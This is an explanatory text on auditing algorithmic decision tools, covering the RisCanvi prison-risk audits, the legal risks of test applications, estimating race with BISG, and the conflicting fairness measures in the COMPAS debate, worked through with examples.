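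One finding was that 82 percent of the people rated medium or high risk did not reoffend. The figures are consistent if about 11 percent of the sample reoffended. Of 1,000 people, 110 would reoffend, and the tool would flag 85 of them. It would also flag 383 of the other 890, so 383 of the 468 flagged people, or 82 percent, would be false alarms. (AlgorithmWatch calls the 82 percent the false positive rate, but that rate is 383 of 890, or 43 percent.) These figures can't show whether the tool is biased, because they cover everyone together. A justice department official told AlgorithmWatch that there were no separate figures for women or foreigners, since the tool's purpose was to assess individuals.

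### The Eticas audit of RisCanvi

Catalan prison staff interview each prisoner about every six months and record 10 risk factors in the short screening version of the assessment or 43 in the full version. Software uses these factors to assign a risk level for each of five outcomes: self-harm, violence in prison, breaking the terms of leave, violent reoffending, and reoffending of any kind. Staff consult the results when they decide on temporary leave and advise on parole.

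Eticas audited the tool without access to its code or internal data and published the results in 2024. Eticas' *Automating (In)Justice* describes interviews with prisoners and with professionals inside and outside the prison system, as well as a "comparative output" audit. *Community-led AI Audits*, by Galdon-Clavell, Wu and Byrum, defines this kind of audit as comparing a tool's predictions with what actually happened, or with another system or benchmark. Desmarais, in *Algorithm used in Catalan prisons has ‘substantial deficiencies,’ audit finds*, reports that the data covered about 3,600 people released in 2015 and that the team said it was the only public data set.

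The interviews produced the most convincing findings. Prisoners lacked legal support and often didn't know about the system or their own risk level, so they could not challenge it. Lawyers and psychologists who worked with the ratings often didn't fully understand them. Source code would not have revealed these problems, but interviews are better at showing that a problem exists than at measuring how common it is.

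Eticas also found that staff changed the tool's result in less than 5 percent of cases, and took this as a sign that RisCanvi runs with minimal human intervention. The official who spoke to AlgorithmWatch said staff agreed with the tool in at least 95 percent of cases, but insisted that it only guides decisions. Staff may be deferring to the software, or they may agree with it because they supplied the information it uses. To tell which, an auditor would need to know what staff thought before they saw the rating.

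The weakest part of the Eticas audit is the reverse engineering. Eticas reports "arbitrary correlations" between risk factors and concludes that the tool is neither reliable nor fair. But a sensible formula can look arbitrary to someone who is missing one of its inputs. For example, RisCanvi's screening formula for violence in prison adds three points each for a history of violence, earlier misconduct in prison, and a drug or alcohol problem, and two for lack of money. It subtracts three if the prisoner is serving a sentence rather than awaiting trial, and a score of five or more means high risk. If two men both have a history of violence and a drug problem, the one awaiting trial scores six and is high risk, while the one serving a sentence scores three and is low risk. An outsider without data on legal status would see two men with the same risk factors but opposite ratings.

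Assuming the wrong shape for a tool's formula causes similar problems. In its analysis of COMPAS, ProPublica assumed that the score changed linearly with age. A later partial reconstruction of COMPAS from Florida records suggests that the relationship is curved. If so, part of the effect that ProPublica attributed to race may have been due to age.

The justice department did not answer Desmarais's questions about the audit. Antonio Andrés Pueyo, the psychologist who led the tool's design, replied that RisCanvi had changed substantially since 2015. He is partly right, because new formulas for general reoffending and for breaking leave came into use in 2019. But when Eticas published its audit, the weights for the other three outcomes, including violent reoffending, still dated from 2010.

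In 2025 the department told the Catalan newspaper Ara that an external audit had found "a robust predictive capacity" in RisCanvi and that it was recalibrating the tool (*A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents...*, 2025). The department put the tool's success rate at 75 to 80 percent. Andrés Pueyo, in *I Jornadas de Investigación en Criminología* (2025), says that RisCanvi supports professional judgment and is not an autonomous AI system, and that the department is working on the audit's recommendations.

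### RisCanvi with official data

The department commissioned that external audit, Dribia Data Research's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), and Departament de Justícia, Drets i Memòria's *Auditoria de l'algorisme RisCanvi* (2024) made it public. The Dribia report is dated January 2024, six months before Women in AI's *Announcing the Results of the First DIVERSIFAIR Audit* (2024) presented the Eticas audit as the first scrutiny of the tool. Dribia, a Spanish data firm, had access to 220,672 assessments and the source code. It found that the code used a cutoff of 0.97 for one of the screening scores while the documentation gave 3.20, so an auditor relying on the documentation would have tested a different version of the tool from the one in use.

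Dribia's data on reoffending after release came from a file of 3,562 people released in 2015, apparently the same data that Eticas used. The file had no risk factors for 855 of them. Dribia's copy contained an identifier that linked each person to the prison service's records, so Dribia could fill many of the gaps, but an outsider with the public version could not.

Dribia Data Research found that the full version of RisCanvi failed to rate as high risk 72 percent of those who reoffended violently and 81 percent of those who reoffended at all. The cutoffs prioritize avoiding false alarms over catching reoffenders. The firm reported no serious discriminatory bias in the full version, but this conclusion is generous given that it had defined an acceptable ratio of error rates as 0.8 to 1.2. Among people who did not reoffend, the full version rated foreigners high risk for general reoffending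 only 0.56 times as often as Spaniards. The firm gave little weight to this disparity against Spaniards because it was looking mainly for errors against foreigners, women and people under 30. The screening version also missed foreign reoffenders 1.9 times as often as Spanish ones. RisCanvi may underrate the risk of foreign prisoners reoffending, or some of them may leave Spain after release, in which case Catalan records would miss any later crimes.

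An earlier study, *Enhancing a Recidivism Prediction Tool With Machine Learning* (Karimi-Haghighi and Castillo, 2021), used official data on 2,027 people whom staff had assessed between 2010 and 2013. It converted the scores for general reoffending to a scale from 0 to 1. Among people who did not reoffend, Spaniards averaged 0.14 and foreigners 0.13, which looks fair. The study also calculated the AUC, the chance that the tool gives a randomly chosen reoffender a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender, which would be 0.5 for a coin toss. The AUC was 0.72 for Spaniards and 0.59 for foreigners, and 0.75 for older prisoners and 0.58 for those under 30. The tool was therefore not much better than guessing for foreigners and for prisoners under 30, and an audit of average scores alone would have missed this. The groups were fairly small, so the exact values are uncertain.

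Official access still left gaps in the data. Karimi-Haghighi and Castillo started with 7,239 people, but only 2,634 had a nationality on record, and there were too few women to compare the sexes. Ara reports that 79 percent of the 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022 had no valid assessment at the time, so a table of the tool's errors would leave them out.

### The legal risks of testing without permission

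Sending test applications carries risks that reading public records does not, because many websites' terms of service forbid false information, multiple accounts or automated data collection. A company that catches an auditor breaking these terms can close the accounts or sue for breach of contract. Eticas Foundation therefore recommends checking local law and the terms of service before designing the tests.

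Auditors in the United States also worried that they could be imprisoned under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. The Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization or to exceed authorized access, and some prosecutors argued that breaking a website's terms of service was enough. In 2016 Christian Sandvig, three other academics and a media company challenged the law in court. Two of the academics, Alan Mislove and Christo Wilson, wanted to post fake job adverts and candidate profiles on hiring sites to test the ranking algorithms for discrimination. In Sandvig v. Barr (2020), a federal judge in Washington, DC, held that breaking a public website's terms of service does not violate the Act. He then dismissed the case as moot, so he did not finally decide whether the First Amendment protects such research.

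The Supreme Court also read the Act narrowly in Van Buren v. United States (2021). A Georgia police officer had taken money to look up a license plate in a database he was allowed to use, and the Court held that his improper purpose did not make the search a crime under the Act. It left open whether a written ban, without a technical barrier such as a password, can put information off limits. In 2022 the Justice Department said that it would not prosecute people merely for breaking terms of service, for example by creating fictional accounts on hiring sites. The department can change that policy, and it doesn't bind state prosecutors or companies that sue under the Act.

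Auditors could still be sued for breach of contract. hiQ Labs, an analytics company, won an appeal ruling in 2022 that scraping public LinkedIn profiles probably did not violate the Act. Later that year it lost on LinkedIn's claim that it had breached the user agreement.

Fake loan applications are legally riskier than fake résumés because knowingly making a false statement to influence a federally insured bank's lending decision is a separate federal crime, whatever the website's terms say. Testers of lenders therefore usually stop at the inquiry stage or send real people who give their true details. Under a 2013 EU directive on cybercrime, breaking terms of service should not by itself lead to criminal liability for unauthorized access.

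Several groups have proposed a safe harbor, a promise of legal protection for researchers who follow set rules. In 2018 the Knight First Amendment Institute asked Facebook to allow temporary accounts and automated data collection for public-interest research. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to promise not to sue good-faith testers or suspend their accounts. These proposals are voluntary, and a company with something to hide is unlikely to sign up, so legislation would work better. The EU's Digital Services Act gives vetted researchers a right to data from the largest online platforms, but it does not cover a bank's credit model or a prison's risk tool.

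### When nobody has recorded race

Regulation B generally forbids US lenders to ask about race or sex, so an auditor with a record of every decision a lender has made may still not know which applicants are Black. The main exception is home loans, where federal rules require lenders to ask. A lender may also collect the information to test its own compliance. The ban is meant to keep race out of lending decisions, but it also makes discrimination harder to detect.

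Employers can invite applicants to state their race and sex on a separate form, but many people leave it blank, which can distort the result. If Black applicants with weaker prospects are the most likely to skip the question, those who answer will have a higher pass rate than Black applicants as a whole, and the gap with other groups will look too small.

Courts and prisons usually have some record of race or a related trait, though the categories may not suit the audit. Dribia divided prisoners into Spaniards and foreigners, which puts Germans and Moroccans in one group and makes it impossible to detect bias against Spanish Roma. US criminal records often list Hispanic people as white, which can hide a gap between the two groups.

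### Estimating race from surname and neighborhood

When race is missing, American auditors often estimate it with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), a method that RAND researchers developed for health data. Federal agencies used it in a 2013 case against Ally Financial, which agreed to pay $98 million over claims that minority borrowers paid more for car loans. The formula is:

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) ÷ Σₖ [P(k | s) × P(g | k)]

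Here r is a racial group, s is the person's surname and g is their neighborhood. P(r | s) is the share of people with that surname who belong to group r, and P(g | r) is the share of group r that lives in that neighborhood. Both come from census data. The denominator adds up the same product for every group k, so that the probabilities sum to one.

Suppose 50 percent of people with an applicant's surname are Black, 40 percent are white and 10 percent belong to other groups. The applicant's neighborhood is home to 20 of every million Black Americans, 5 of every million white Americans and 10 of every million others. Multiplying each group's surname percentage by its neighborhood rate gives 0.5 × 20 = 10, 0.4 × 5 = 2 and 0.1 × 10 = 1, which add up to 13. Dividing each product by 13 gives a 77 percent probability that the applicant is Black, 15 percent that the applicant is white and 8 percent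 that the applicant belongs to another group.

The formula assumes that among people of the same race, surnames are unrelated to where they live. This is wrong for Somali surnames, for instance, which are more common among Black people in Minneapolis than among Black people in most other places. BISG also does not estimate sex, which auditors usually estimate from first names.

Errors in estimates of applicants' race or sex can make the measured gap larger or smaller than the true one. Suppose a lender approves 400 of 1,000 Black applicants and 600 of 1,000 white applicants. The true gap is 20 percentage points.

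First, suppose the auditor assigns each applicant to their most likely group and misclassifies 20 percent of each group at random. The group labeled Black then includes 800 Black applicants, 320 of them approved, and 200 white applicants, 120 of them approved. The approval rate is 44 percent for applicants labeled Black and 56 percent for those labeled white, so the measured gap shrinks to 12 points.

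In practice the method identifies Black people more easily in mostly Black neighborhoods, so its errors are not random. Suppose 600 of the Black applicants live in such neighborhoods and the lender approves 180 of them, while it approves 220 of the 400 who live elsewhere. The auditor labels those 400 as white and everyone else correctly. The measured approval rates are then 180 of 600, or 30 percent, for Black applicants and 820 of 1,400, or 59 percent, for white applicants, which widens the gap to 29 points.

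Many auditors avoid labels and use the probabilities as weights, so that the applicant in the example above counts as 0.77 of a Black person. This can hide discrimination. Suppose 100 applicants have the same surname and neighborhood, and half are Black and half white, so each is given a 50 percent probability of being Black. The lender approves 20 of the 50 Black applicants and 30 of the 50 white ones. Because every applicant counts equally toward both groups, the estimated approval rate is 50 percent for each and the gap disappears. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2019), by Jiahao Chen, Nathan Kallus and colleagues, shows when labels and weights each give the wrong answer.

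An auditor can check the method of estimating race against similar people whose race is known, for example in mortgage records or the voter files of states that record race. Reporting the gap with several cutoffs and with weights also helps. The FTC calls the technique "dodgy", which is fair if someone uses it to decide a particular person's race, but too harsh if an auditor uses it to estimate a group gap and has measured its errors on comparable people.

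### What privacy law allows

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally forbids processing data on racial or ethnic origin, health and several other sensitive traits. The exceptions include explicit consent and some research under EU or national law. The ban also covers guessing ethnicity from surnames, because the EU's top court ruled in 2022 that it applies to data that reveal a sensitive trait indirectly. Sex and age are not among these sensitive traits, so an audit for sex or age bias has to meet only the GDPR's ordinary rules.

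Article 10(5) of the AI Act adds an exception for bias testing. The vendor of a high-risk tool may process sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough. The vendor may not pass the data to anyone else. It must secure them, limit who can see them, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

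That last condition makes the exception almost useless for an adversarial audit. An outsider could still ask the vendor to run the calculation and share group totals, but would have to trust the vendor's arithmetic. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the Act would extend the exception to deployers, which would help a bank or an employer test a tool it bought.

Outsiders can do better by recruiting volunteers, who can request their own data under the GDPR and give it to an auditor along with their ethnicity. German campaigners collected credit files this way in 2018 to study Schufa, the country's main credit bureau. In 2025 the EU's top court strengthened this right in a case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria, ruling that people are entitled to an explanation of how an automated credit assessment used their data. If the company claims trade secrecy, it must show the disputed information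 to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see. Volunteers are rarely typical of all applicants, though, and people with a bad score have more reason to take part.

US law leaves outsiders freer to estimate race in data they have obtained lawfully, since no general federal privacy law forbids it. Getting the data is harder, because credit bureaus may release a person's file only for purposes that the Fair Credit Reporting Act permits. A researcher therefore normally needs each borrower's written permission or a data set with the identities removed. BISG doesn't work without names and addresses, so whoever removes them has to add the race estimates first.

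## Choosing a fairness measure when the measures conflict

In 2016, ProPublica and Northpointe, the vendor of COMPAS, disagreed about whether the tool was biased, even though they had the race, score and outcome of the same defendants in one Florida county. Both calculated correctly, but they used different measures of fairness. Researchers soon proved that an imperfect tool cannot satisfy both measures when one group has a higher rearrest rate than the other.

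### Six measures and the complaints behind them

Several common fairness measures can be calculated from the table of errors that an auditor draws up for each group. In the formulas below, TP, FP, TN and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives, and N is the size of the group. A tool satisfies a measure if its formula gives the same result for every group.

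| Measure | Formula | Whose complaint it expresses |
|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates | (TP + FP) ÷ N | People whose group gets fewer loans or interviews can complain, whatever the reason. |
| Equal false positive rates | FP ÷ (FP + TN) | A defendant who would not have reoffended can complain of a high-risk mark. |
| Equal false negative rates | FN ÷ (FN + TP) | A capable applicant can complain that a hiring tool missed them. |
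| Equal predictive value | TP ÷ (TP + FP) | A person marked high risk can complain that the mark is less reliable for their group. |

Researchers call equal selection rates statistical or demographic parity. Equal false positive and false negative rates together make up equalized odds.

Calibration concerns the score itself, before anyone sets a cutoff. For every score s, it requires:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, group A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, group B)

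Here S is the score, and Y = 1 means that the predicted outcome happens. If women who score 7 reoffend less often than men who score 7, a woman with that score can object that it overstates her risk. Calibrated scores can still have unequal predictive values at a cutoff, because one group's scores may cluster just above the cutoff while another group's lie far above it.

The last measure, treating like individuals alike, compares people instead of groups. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) traces it to work by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues in 2012. One way to write it is:

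|S(x) − S(x′)| ≤ d(x, x′)

The left side is the difference between two people's scores, and d is how much the two differ in ways that matter to the decision. An applicant who lost out to someone with the same qualifications can complain. Defining d is difficult because someone has to decide whether, say, a year out of work is a relevant difference.

### ProPublica's case against COMPAS

ProPublica chose Broward County because the county used COMPAS for pretrial release and Florida has strong open-records laws. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the sheriff's office gave ProPublica the scores of 18,610 people from 2013 and 2014. The reporters kept the 11,757 whom the county had assessed before trial and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. When they checked 400 cases, they found errors in about 4 percent.

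COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10. ProPublica counted 5 and above, the vendor's "medium" and "high" bands, as a prediction of reoffending. It counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, although arrests are a flawed record of crime. The results covered 7,214 people, including these two groups:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate | 1,901 (51%) | 966 (39%) |
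| Scored 5 or higher | 2,174 (59%) | 854 (35%) |
| False positive rate | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| False negative rate | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Predictive value | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to have a medium or high score. A stricter cutoff of 8 lowered the false positive rates to 16 percent for Black defendants and 5 percent for white defendants, but increased the ratio between them.

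ProPublica illustrated the two errors with a pair of Broward defendants. Brisha Borden, a Black teenager who had taken a child's bicycle and scooter, got a high score and had no new charges two years later. Vernon Prater, a white man with a record of armed robbery, got a low score after shoplifting. He later broke into a warehouse and received an eight-year sentence.

### Northpointe's reply and the later reanalyses

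Northpointe answered that the comparison should use predictive value, which was 63 percent for Black defendants and 59 percent for white ones. A judge sees the score but doesn't know who will reoffend, so they need a given score to be equally reliable for everyone. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) confirmed that COMPAS was roughly calibrated by race and that its predictive values were similar at all but the lowest cutoffs.

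The match was not exact. Among defendants with low scores, 35 percent of Black and 29 percent of white defendants reoffended, a gap too large to attribute to chance. If anything, a given COMPAS score slightly understated the rearrest risk of Black defendants. The tool therefore erred in their favor by Northpointe's standard, even though it was biased against them by ProPublica's.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had dropped people with less than two years of follow-up only if they had not reoffended, which left too many reoffenders in the sample. Correcting this mistake lowers the overall base rate from 45.1 to 36.2 percent. The false positive rate hardly changes, because it covers only people who did not reoffend. But the predictive value for defendants as a whole falls from 61 to about 52 percent if the error rates stay exactly as ProPublica reported them.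 The mistake therefore made COMPAS look more reliable than it was, but it did not create the racial gap in false positives.

COMPAS had a clearer problem with how it scored women. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) reports that fewer than half of women with a score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60 percent of men with the same score. A woman with a 7 was about as likely to reoffend as a man with a 5. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it.

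In *The Biased Algorithm*, a 2019 law review article, Hamilton compares Hispanic defendants with everyone else in ProPublica's data. Among defendants COMPAS placed in the high-risk band, 57 percent of Hispanics reoffended, compared with 75 percent of the others. COMPAS also identified a smaller share of the Hispanic reoffenders, placing only 14 percent of them in the high-risk band. Hamilton concludes that there is no need to choose between ProPublica's measure and Northpointe's, because COMPAS fails Hispanics on both.

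The finding on predictive value is strong, but the finding on missed reoffenders is weaker than it sounds, because a reoffender whom the tool misses is treated more leniently. ProPublica's main complaint was about false positives. Suppose 370 of 1,000 Hispanic defendants reoffend, which is about the rate in the data. The high band then includes 52 of them, and if they make up 57 percent of the Hispanics in that band, it also includes 39 of the 630 who did not reoffend. That is a false positive rate of 6 percent, compared with about 9 percent for everyone else by the same calculation. High scores were therefore less reliable for Hispanics, even though their false positive rate was slightly lower.

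The evidence on violent crime is more limited. None of the Hispanic defendants who scored 7 or 10 on the violent crime scale committed a new violent offense, which suggests that very few Hispanic defendants had those scores.

### Chouldechova's identity

Chouldechova showed that the racial gap in COMPAS's error rates was bound to appear. The proof uses only the definitions of a group's base rate (p), predictive value (PPV), false positive rate (FPR) and false negative rate (FNR).

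In a group of N people, Np have the outcome. The tool catches Np × (1 − FNR) of them, which is the number of true positives. For every true positive there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives, so multiplying the two gives the number of false positives. Dividing that by N(1 − p), the number of people without the outcome, gives the false positive rate:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

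If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, the last two factors are the same for both. The first factor rises with the base rate, so a larger share of innocent people must be wrongly flagged in the group with the higher base rate.

Suppose PPV is 0.6 and FNR is 0.4 in both groups, and each group has 1,000 people.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
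| True positives (60% of them) | 300 | 180 |
| Everyone marked high risk | 500 | 300 |
| False positives | 200 | 120 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 0.40 | 0.17 |

If a vendor lowers group A's false positive rate to 0.17 and keeps high-risk marks right 60 percent of the time, the tool can catch only 26 percent of group A's reoffenders, instead of 60 percent. If the tool still catches 60 percent of them at that lower rate, a high-risk mark would be right 78 percent of the time in group A but 60 percent in group B. Members of group B could then complain that the mark is less reliable for them.

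The identity also splits the gap that ProPublica found into three factors. The false positive rate for Black defendants was 1.91 times the rate for white defendants. The difference in base rates contributes a factor of 1.63. COMPAS also flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders (72 percent, against 52 percent of white ones), which contributes a factor of 1.38. The slightly higher predictive value for Black defendants contributes a factor of 0.85, which lowers the ratio. None of these factors is a measure of bias by itself, since the share of reoffenders a tool flags also depends on how risk is spread within each group.

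Moving a shared cutoff does not resolve the conflict between the measures. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) simulates a calibrated score for two groups with base rates of 50 and 30 percent. At every shared cutoff, the group with the higher base rate has more false positives and fewer false negatives.

### The Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan theorem

A similar result holds for scores with no cutoff at all. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, set three conditions:

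- The scores are calibrated within each group, and a score of 0.3 means a 30 percent chance of the outcome.
- People who have the outcome get the same average score in each group.
- People who do not have the outcome get the same average score in each group.

They proved that a tool can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. The reason takes a few lines of algebra. Let y be the average score of people who have the outcome and x the average score of those who do not. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate:

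p × y + (1 − p) × x = p

This rearranges to x = [p/(1 − p)] × (1 − y). If two groups share the same x and y but have different base rates, the equation can hold for both only when x is 0 and y is 1, which means everyone who will reoffend scores 1 and everyone else scores 0.

Neither exception helps much in practice, because no court has a perfect predictor and base rates usually differ at least a little. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a tool can come close to meeting all three conditions only if it comes close to one of the exceptions. The auditor decides how large a violation to tolerate. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) cites experiments from 2023 in which models, especially accurate ones, could often meet several measures at once if small violations were allowed. COMPAS had little chance of benefiting from such an allowance, because it ranked a random pair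 of defendants correctly only about 64 percent of the time and the base rates differed by 12 percentage points.

The theorem applies to human judges too, so abolishing the software would not end the conflict. Hiding race from the software would not end it either. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) considers a designer who removes all information about group membership from a model's inputs, both overall and among people with the same outcome. When base rates differ, the remaining inputs contain nothing useful for prediction.

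### Do unequal error rates show bias?

Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that a difference in false positive rates between groups usually doesn't show that a tool is unfair. In their view, a fair court sets one level of acceptable risk and applies it to everyone. If society would detain four people to prevent one violent crime, the court should detain anyone whose risk is above 25 percent. A group with more people above that line will normally have a higher false positive rate, even if the court treats people with the same risk identically.

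Equalizing the rates would mean using a different risk threshold for each group. In Broward County, the least harmful way to do this would be to detain white defendants with a risk above 17 percent and Black defendants with a risk above 31 percent. (The 2018 paper assigns these thresholds to the wrong groups, as its own discussion shows.) The court would then detain a white defendant with a 20 percent risk and release a Black defendant with a 30 percent risk.

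False positive rates can also improve for bad reasons. Suppose the police start arresting many more Black people for minor drug offenses, and COMPAS correctly gives 1,000 of them low scores. The false positive rate ProPublica calculated for Black defendants would drop from 45 to 29 percent, although the tool would still flag everyone it flagged before. A vendor can get a similar effect by making the tool less accurate. Corbett-Davies and Goel blurred the scores of Black defendants until the false positive rates matched, which left the scores barely better than guesses.

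The argument is a convincing warning against treating every gap as discrimination. But it assumes that the risk estimates are right, and biased arrest records would distort them, so it is a less convincing reason to ignore the gap. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge this problem and suggest predicting arrests for violent crime, where they expect less distortion.

Error rates also show whom a tool's mistakes harm. Chouldechova considers a policy in which a high score adds a fixed amount to a sentence. If it added 12 months, then at the error rates ProPublica reported, among defendants who would not have reoffended, Black defendants would serve about two and a half months more on average than white defendants. They would serve this extra time even if everyone were judged by the same standard.

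Calibration can also miss discrimination, as Corbett-Davies and Goel show with an example about redlining, the practice of refusing loans to whole neighborhoods. Suppose a bank scores people only by postcode and rejects anyone with a default risk above 15 percent. Most of its Black applicants live in a postcode where 20 percent of borrowers of every race default. Half the applicants there have steady incomes and a risk of 5 percent, and the other half have a risk of 35 percent. The score is calibrated, since 20 percent of both Black and white applicants with that score default. But because the bank ignores income, it rejects the safe applicants in that postcode along with the risky ones. An auditor can catch this by checking whether information the bank left out would have separated the two groups.

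Broad labels can hide discrimination in a similar way. A vendor could set a lower threshold for labelling members of one group "high risk", and the people given that label could still have the same average risk in every group. An auditor should therefore ask for the underlying scores.

### The philosophers' dispute

Some philosophers think most of these measures have nothing to do with fairness as such. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), Brian Hedden imagines giving each person a coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads, then sending the people at random into two rooms. A predictor uses each label as the score and predicts heads if the chance is above one half.

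| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 0.75, 8 at 0.125 | 10 at 0.6, 10 at 0.4 |
| Base rate of heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| False negative rate | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Predictive value | 9 of 12 | 6 of 10 |
| Selection rate | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

Nobody has treated the people in either room unfairly, yet every measure in the table that involves a prediction differs between the rooms, even with equal base rates. Hedden considers 11 measures and concludes that all except calibration are not requirements of fairness, though violating one may still be evidence of unfairness somewhere.

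*People are not coins* (2022) replies that the coin example doesn't carry over to most real predictions about people. A coin's label gives that coin's own chance, whereas a credit score is based on how other, similar people behaved. A borrower can reasonably object to being judged by other people's records, and that objection doesn't arise in the coin example.

In *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), Robert Long argues against equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. He points out that base rates differ far more between men and women than between racial groups. Anyone who calls the racial gap in false positives unfair therefore has to explain why a larger gap between men and women would be acceptable.

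Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, criticises calibration too, disputing the common idea that a calibrated score "means the same thing" for everyone. Each person belongs to many groups, and only a perfect predictor is calibrated for all of them. For example, a Black woman's COMPAS score of 7 means about the same as a white defendant's 7 if the judge considers race, but it overstates her risk if the judge considers sex. Calibration by race doesn't settle which comparison the judge should use.

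Michele Loi and Christoph Heitz argue in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (2022) that miscalibration and unequal error rates are each unfair in some settings but not in others. This is the most useful view for auditors because it leads them to examine what the tool's user does with the score.

### What law and practice measure

Hiring law starts by comparing groups' selection rates, using the impact ratio and the four-fifths rule. These rates can be calculated without knowing how applicants would have performed, which *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) gives as a reason for their popularity in legal and professional standards.

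How well a test predicts performance matters when the employer has to show that the test is job related. Psychologists check whether the same regression line relates test scores to later performance in every group. Hamilton calls this the gold standard for detecting bias in a test, and it is similar to checking calibration.

Analysts of lending also begin with approval rates, partly because public mortgage records show who got a loan but not who repaid it. Lenders have repayment data on the loans they made, so they can check calibration for those loans. Coots and colleagues tested calibration on online personal loans and found that a model overestimated women's risk.

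In criminal justice, the usual checks are calibration and the AUC, according to Corbett-Davies and Goel. Chouldechova finds equal selection rates hard to justify for predicting reoffending but well suited to employment. Courts have asked for a more basic check, a study showing that the tool works on the people it scores. In Loomis, the Wisconsin court wanted such a study but allowed COMPAS without one. Hamilton contrasts this with Ewert v. Canada (2018), in which Canada's Supreme Court ruled for an Indigenous prisoner because the prison service had not checked whether its risk tools were valid for Indigenous people.

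No major US discrimination statute requires equal error rates, equal predictive value or calibration. New York City's Local Law 144 comes closest to adopting a formula, since it makes employers publish impact ratios for automated hiring tools, but it sets no minimum ratio. Discrimination claims depend on why a gap exists and whether the employer or lender can justify it, and none of the formulas measures either.

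The usual way to equalize error rates, setting a separate cutoff for each group, also creates legal problems. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cutoffs on employment tests by race or sex, and a court that set different cutoffs by race would face strict scrutiny. No real tool could satisfy a law that required both calibration and equal error rates.

### Choosing a measure and stating it before the test

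The choice of measure should start from the decision and the harm a mistake would do. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests equal false positive rates for detention, because a false positive means locking up someone who would not have offended. For a screening test that leads to a second look, it suggests equal false negative rates. When a professional reads the score and applies a single cutoff, it recommends calibration. For a résumé screener, it usually makes sense to compare selection rates first, then false negative rates if the employer has some independent evidence of who was qualified.

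The auditor then has to check the chosen measure against the legal claim and the data. False positive rates are of little use in a Title VII case if nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have performed. If the data include outcomes only for people the court released, any error rate describes only those people.

Even a well-chosen measure can give a false alarm in a small group. Suppose a fair tool passes half of all applicants. With a group of 20, chance will push the impact ratio below 0.8 in about 13 percent of audits, compared with about 0.2 percent for a group of 200. Ferrara therefore recommends replacing fixed thresholds with statistical tests that account for group size, and calculating in advance the smallest gap the audit could detect.

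The auditor should record all of this in a dated document before seeing any results. For a bail tool, it might say: "Among defendants released before trial and not rearrested within two years, we will compare the share of Black and white defendants who scored 5 or higher. We will report bias in error rates if the gap is at least 5 percentage points and its 95 percent confidence interval excludes zero." The document should also give the reason for the measure, the source of the race data and the cutoff, and name any other measures the auditor will report as background.

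Without such a document, an auditor looking for a failure or a vendor looking for a pass can keep trying measures until one gives that result. Testing four measures at two cutoffs for three pairs of groups takes 24 comparisons. Even if the tool were perfectly fair on all of them, testing each one at the usual 5 percent level would flag about one by chance.

The published report should include the full table of counts for each group, so that readers who prefer another measure can calculate it. ProPublica released its data and calculations, which let Chouldechova, Hamilton and others check its conclusions against measures it had not chosen.

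## Measuring gaps in real decisions

An auditor who has a log of real decisions and a record of people's race or sex can begin by comparing how often each group receives a favorable decision. Auditors of lending and sentencing tools usually then compare decisions with later outcomes, such as repayment or rearrest, but records of these outcomes have their own gaps and biases.

### The impact ratio and the z-test

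Suppose a résumé screener passes 60 of 100 white applicants and 45 of 100 Black applicants. The impact ratio is 0.45/0.60, or 0.75, which is below four-fifths. A fair screener could also produce this gap by luck, since a different 200 people might have applied that month. The usual check is a two-sample z-test, which divides the gap by the size of gap that chance typically produces:

z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

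In this formula, s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. In the example, p is 105/200, or 0.525, and the denominator is 0.071. That makes z 0.15/0.071, or 2.1. By chance alone, z would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 only about 5 percent of the time, so auditors conventionally call this gap statistically significant.

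With 40 applicants in each group and the same pass rates, the ratio is still 0.75 but z drops to 1.3. With 10,000 in each group and pass rates of 60 and 57 percent, z is 4.3 even though the ratio of 0.95 looks harmless. An auditor needs both the z-test, to judge whether a gap is more than chance, and the ratio, to judge its size.

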